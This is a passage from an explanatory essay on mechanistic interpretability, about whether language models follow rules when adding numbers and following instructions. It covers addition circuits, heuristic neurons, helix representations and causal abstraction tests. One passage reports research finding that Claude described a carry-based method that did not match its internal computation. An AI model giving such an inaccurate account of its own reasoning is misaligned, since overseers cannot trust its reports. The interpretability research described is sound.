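On this view, a language model that departs from a strict rule may be behaving like a competent speaker. Even the instruction "state the antonym" is less rule-like than it looks, since the opposite of "old" is "young" for a person and "new" for a house. But Weissweiler and colleagues allow rule-like constructions as a limiting case and accept that rules are crucial in mathematics, logic and programming. So their argument gives no reason to expect a model to add two numbers without a rule.

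In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, ranging from memorised text and shallow shortcuts to compact general procedures. They reject the idea that a model must have a single mechanism for each task. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway promotes sports in general, another promotes basketball because of the name, and their combined effect produces the answer.

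A cruder mechanism can also override a general one. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on syllogisms that found a circuit sensitive to logical form, but other mechanisms sometimes outweighed its effect. Models were less likely to accept a valid argument with the implausible premise "All apples are vegetations" than a valid argument about edible fruit. So although the network has a mechanism for the rule of inference, the rule alone isn't enough to predict the model's answer.

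Griffiths and colleagues point out that people's knowledge of the world also interferes with their judgements of validity. Beckmann and Queloz respond to this kind of comparison by arguing that people can notice and override their shortcuts, and that they try to explain many facts by a few principles. This argument is about how people manage their mechanisms, so it doesn't show that those mechanisms are any less mixed than those of language models.

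### Adding 36 and 59

The textbook method for adding 36 and 59 works from right to left. Six plus nine is 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. Three plus five plus the carried 1 is 9, so the answer is 95. The method is explicit, works for numbers of any length, and predicts characteristic mistakes, such as 85 when someone forgets the carry.

Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches 95 differently, according to Anthropic's 2025 analysis in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers approximated the model's computation with features, components that each respond to a recognisable pattern, and traced how the features influence one another. They found two main paths:

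- A rough path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at a sum near 92.
- A precise path detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model doesn't have to carry a 1, because the estimate of size already rules out 85.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer prompt and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. The textbook rule fits Claude's answer and appears in its explanation, but nothing suggests that Claude consulted it. This result applies to answers that a model gives without writing out its working.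 When models write out their working, they can use a written carry as input to the next step, as Zhu and colleagues found for multiplication.

The precise path still has general structure. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 ended at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model could work out the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

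By the common-cause criterion, Claude therefore embodies the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. This rule applies in very different contexts but covers only one pair of digits. Covering every pair would take 55 such rules, if the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. Together they would form a lookup table, though a far smaller one than a table of whole sums.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had earlier gone further in denying that models use a general procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they examined individual neurons in two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that the models combine many simple heuristics rather than memorising every sum or following one algorithm. When Llama-3-8B computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of numbers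 in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and many of them raise the logit of the correct answer, 158.

About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough to reproduce most of Llama-3-8B's performance. An automatic procedure classed 91 per cent of these neurons as heuristics. The criterion was fairly loose. A neuron qualified for a type of heuristic if the prompts that activated it overlapped with the expected ones by more than 60 per cent, so a substantial part of its activity could remain unexplained.

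Each heuristic covers many sums, so even a "bag of heuristics" contains small generalisations, but no single component explains all the answers. Many separate neurons can still form one system, and the list of heuristics doesn't show whether these do.

### Addition on a set of circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that there is such a system. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In their account, the model represents each number by its position along a line and on several circles, a shape they call a generalised helix:

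$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right]^{\top}\quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Here $h_a$ is the residual stream at the number $a$, and $C$ is a fitted matrix. The list has nine entries, including one cosine and one sine for each period $T$. On the circle with period 10, the number 36 is six-tenths of the way round and 59 is nine-tenths. Adding the two rotations gives one and a half turns, which ends at the halfway point, where 5, 15 and the sum, 95, all sit. A full turn doesn't change the position, so this circle gives the last digit of the sum without a carrying step.

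GPT-J appears to carry out the calculation in four stages.

1. Its early layers represent both numbers as helices, each at its own token.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies this information to the last token.
3. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum.
4. MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits for possible answers.

To test the representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the fitted helix into the model in place of the number's actual state. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the actual state. Patching in the nine directions in which the states vary most raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses when it adds, but it did worse than these directions on three of five other tasks, including division by 5.

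The evidence for the whole procedure is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks combine two helices into one using identities such as $\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$, but they could not isolate this computation. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, which may use other methods as well.

The two accounts of neurons overlap. Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could count as a heuristic in one and as a reading of the period-10 circle in the other. The accounts differ mainly on whether the neurons share an underlying structure. The patching results support a shared representation of numbers, at least for addition, but it is less certain that there is one shared procedure.

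Beckmann and Queloz describe a clearer case, in which Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a tiny one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round like hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13. The model first memorised its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it also became accurate on sums it had never encountered. It was then adding rotations on circles with five different frequencies, and penalties on large weights had helped remove the memorised answers. Because one compact mechanism produced the answers for all pairs of numbers, the model meets the common-cause criterion for an implicit rule of addition, although that rule uses rotations rather than digits and carrying.

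### What the mistakes reveal about the method

The methods differ in the errors they predict. Suppose each of the four circles scores a candidate answer $c$ by the cosine of the angle between $c$ and 95 on that circle. This simplifies the real neurons' effects on the logits, which are periodic but more complicated.

| Candidate answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
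| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 or 100 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The most likely wrong answers are the numbers exactly ten away, because they differ from 95 only on the largest circle. The two paths in Claude would make the same kind of mistake if the rough estimate were 89 instead of 92, because the closest number ending in 5 would then be 85.

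GPT-J's errors fit this pattern. It got 19.5 per cent of the sums wrong, and more than half of the wrong answers were numbers. Of these, 45.7 per cent were ten too low and 27.9 per cent were ten too high. Failing to carry would explain only answers that are too low, and only when the last digits add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common when the answer was ten too low than otherwise. GPT-J also has a general bias towards smaller numbers, which would explain why its errors are more often too low than too high.

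Someone who described GPT-J as using the textbook rule with occasional lapses would therefore predict most of its correct answers but misunderstand its mistakes. Smolensky described this kind of situation, in which the rule is a good approximation and a more detailed account explains the failures.

Models that write a sum digit by digit face a different problem, because they produce the leftmost digit before working out the carries from the right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, attribute models' errors to a heuristic that looks only one digit ahead. In 248 + 357, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether the hundreds digit should be 5 or 6 depends on the ones digits, which the heuristic doesn't include.

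With two numbers, this uncertainty arises when a column adds up to 9, which happens for one in ten pairs of random digits. With four numbers, as much as 3 can carry over from the column to the right, so any column total ending in 7, 8 or 9 is uncertain. This happens in three cases in ten. Baeumel and colleagues report that the heuristic works fairly well for two numbers and fails for more than two. The textbook rule also gets harder to apply with more numbers, but that is no reason to expect errors to concentrate in these columns.

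### Testing whether a network carries out an algorithm

Several accounts can describe the same correct answers, so researchers need to test an account against a network's internal states. Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed such a test in 2021, based on causal abstraction. An experimenter writes an algorithm, proposes which internal state corresponds to each of its variables, and checks whether changing the variable and changing the state have the same effect.

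The test could start with an algorithm that reads the instruction, stores the requested relation in a variable $R$, and then applies $R$ to the input.

1. The base prompt asks for the comparative of "tall", and the source prompt asks for the antonym of "hot".
2. In the algorithm, the experimenter replaces the base prompt's value of $R$ with the source prompt's value. The algorithm now gives "short".
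3. In the network, the experimenter copies the state that supposedly holds $R$ from the source run into the base run.
4. The two answers are compared over many such pairs of prompts.

If the network also answers "short", the state behaves like $R$. If it answers "cold", the copied state probably held a finished answer. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network $N$ and the algorithm $A$ agree after the swap:

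$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[N_{R\leftarrow s}(b)=A_{R\leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs $(b, s)$ of a base prompt $b$ and a source prompt $s$. The bracket is 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise.

A variable may be spread over many entries of a vector. In a later method, distributed alignment search, the experimenter trains a rotation $Q$ of the vector so that a few of the rotated coordinates hold the variable, then swaps only those coordinates:

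$$h' = Q^{\top}\left[P\,Q\,h_s + (I-P)\,Q\,h_b\right]$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, so the new state $h'$ takes the variable from the source state $h_s$ and everything else from the base state $h_b$. A swap at one layer can miss a variable that is spread over several layers if their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied an extension of this method in 2023 to Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. They instructed it to say yes only if an amount of money lay between two given prices. The model's states aligned well with an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the amount is above the lower price and one for whether it is below the upper price. The alignment held when they changed the inputs and instructions. This is good evidence of general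 structure in how one model applied one written rule.

### When too many algorithms fit

An algorithm can pass the test without being the only correct description. A network that detects whether exactly one of two statements is true might check that at least one is true and that they are not both true, or it might check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively through explanations of small networks trained on logical functions like this one. They found that several algorithms could pass the causal test in the same network, and that one algorithm could align with different parts of it.

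Some of these cases are harmless. "Apply the requested relation" and a detailed account of how a model finds the antonym can both be true, because they describe the same process at different levels of detail. The problem arises when two proposed algorithms, described at the same level of detail, include incompatible intermediate steps.

Denis Sutter and colleagues raised a more serious objection in 2025. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be aligned with any network if the mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's states can be arbitrarily complex. One of their experiments used the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Language models with random weights can't do this task, but with a flexible enough mapping, the interchange intervention accuracy for such models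 still reached 100 per cent.

This is possible because the mapping between internal states and variables can itself do the computation that the experimenter credits to the network. If every prompt leads to a different internal state, a powerful mapping can recover the prompt from the state, compute the variable, and select a new state that produces the desired output. Such a result shows how capable the mapping is. Kripke's sceptic reinterprets past uses of "plus" as meaning quus, and an unrestricted mapping allows similar freedom in interpreting internal states.

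Requiring the mapping to be linear, as distributed alignment search does, removes much of this freedom. It also assumes that networks store variables linearly, and whether they appear to do so can depend on which variables the experimenter chooses. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. When researchers looked for black and white discs, linear probes did poorly, while nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. When other researchers looked for "mine" and "yours" from the current player's point of view, linear probes were almost perfect. Researchers who used only linear probes for black and white discs would have found no clear representation of the board.

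Experimenters can add other restrictions:

- They can fit the mapping on some words and instructions and test it on others, so that it can't succeed by memorising prompts.
- They can fit the same mapping to a network with random weights. A high score there means that the mapping is too powerful.
- They can prefer simpler mappings and report how accuracy rises as the mapping becomes more complex.

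None of these gives a principled limit on how complex a mapping can be. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction shows little without an assumption about how networks encode information. Linear mappings that work on new inputs are still useful evidence, but they support the claim that a network uses a particular algorithm only under that assumption.

A model's mistakes provide a further check, which experimenters often leave out. In their patching tests, Kantamneni and Tegmark used only sums that the model got right, and Nikankin and colleagues also selected correctly answered prompts. This reduces noise, but rival accounts of how a model works usually all predict the correct answers. A proposed algorithm faces a harder test if it must also predict which wrong answers the model gives, without having been fitted to them.

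Researchers also differ on whether to aim for a complete account of a network. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, the team's *Interpretability team priorities update*, by Jack Lindsey, reported that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, with more focus on research likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

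In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if that is right, it would not settle whether the evidence needs a description in terms of rules. Nikankin and colleagues could interpret most of the important neurons in their models, and they found a collection of heuristics.

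### Rules in the mechanisms for following instructions

A system can follow a rule in three senses. It can consult an explicit rule, have an implicit one built in, or merely behave as a rule describes. The main mechanisms fit these senses as follows.

- **Instruction text:** A written instruction is an explicit rule whenever attention heads read it and a change in its wording changes the answer, but that alone doesn't predict when a model will lose track of it among many others.
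- **Instruction and function vectors:** A vector that makes a model produce antonyms for many different words embodies an implicit rule, though "give the opposite" doesn't predict that multiple-choice examples will produce an almost unrelated vector.
- **Filter heads:** These heads embody a general procedure for choosing items that meet a criterion, but that rule doesn't predict that a planted match flag can make the model choose a monkey when asked for a vehicle.
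- **Symbol abstraction and retrieval heads:** Together with the heads that predict the next role, these embody rules such as "repeat the first item", since they work with arbitrary tokens.
- **Binding:** Matching labels embody the rule "give the attribute that belongs to this name", whereas only an account of how the model locates pairs explains why errors in long lists often come from neighbouring pairs.
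- **Compliance signals:** Probes that detect whether a response obeys an instruction show only that the states fit a description in terms of compliance, and steering gives better evidence of implicit rules for particular constraints.
- **Instruction hierarchy:** "The system prompt wins" fits the behaviour of some models well, but it doesn't predict how much the outcome depends on the position of the instructions.
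- **Policies learned in training:** A policy becomes an explicit rule when a model writes it into its reasoning and uses it there, and is at most implicit when the model acts on it without doing so.
- **Addition:** The textbook rule merely fits most of the sums that models answer at once, while the rotating circles, where they account for the answers, embody a different rule that also predicts errors of ten.
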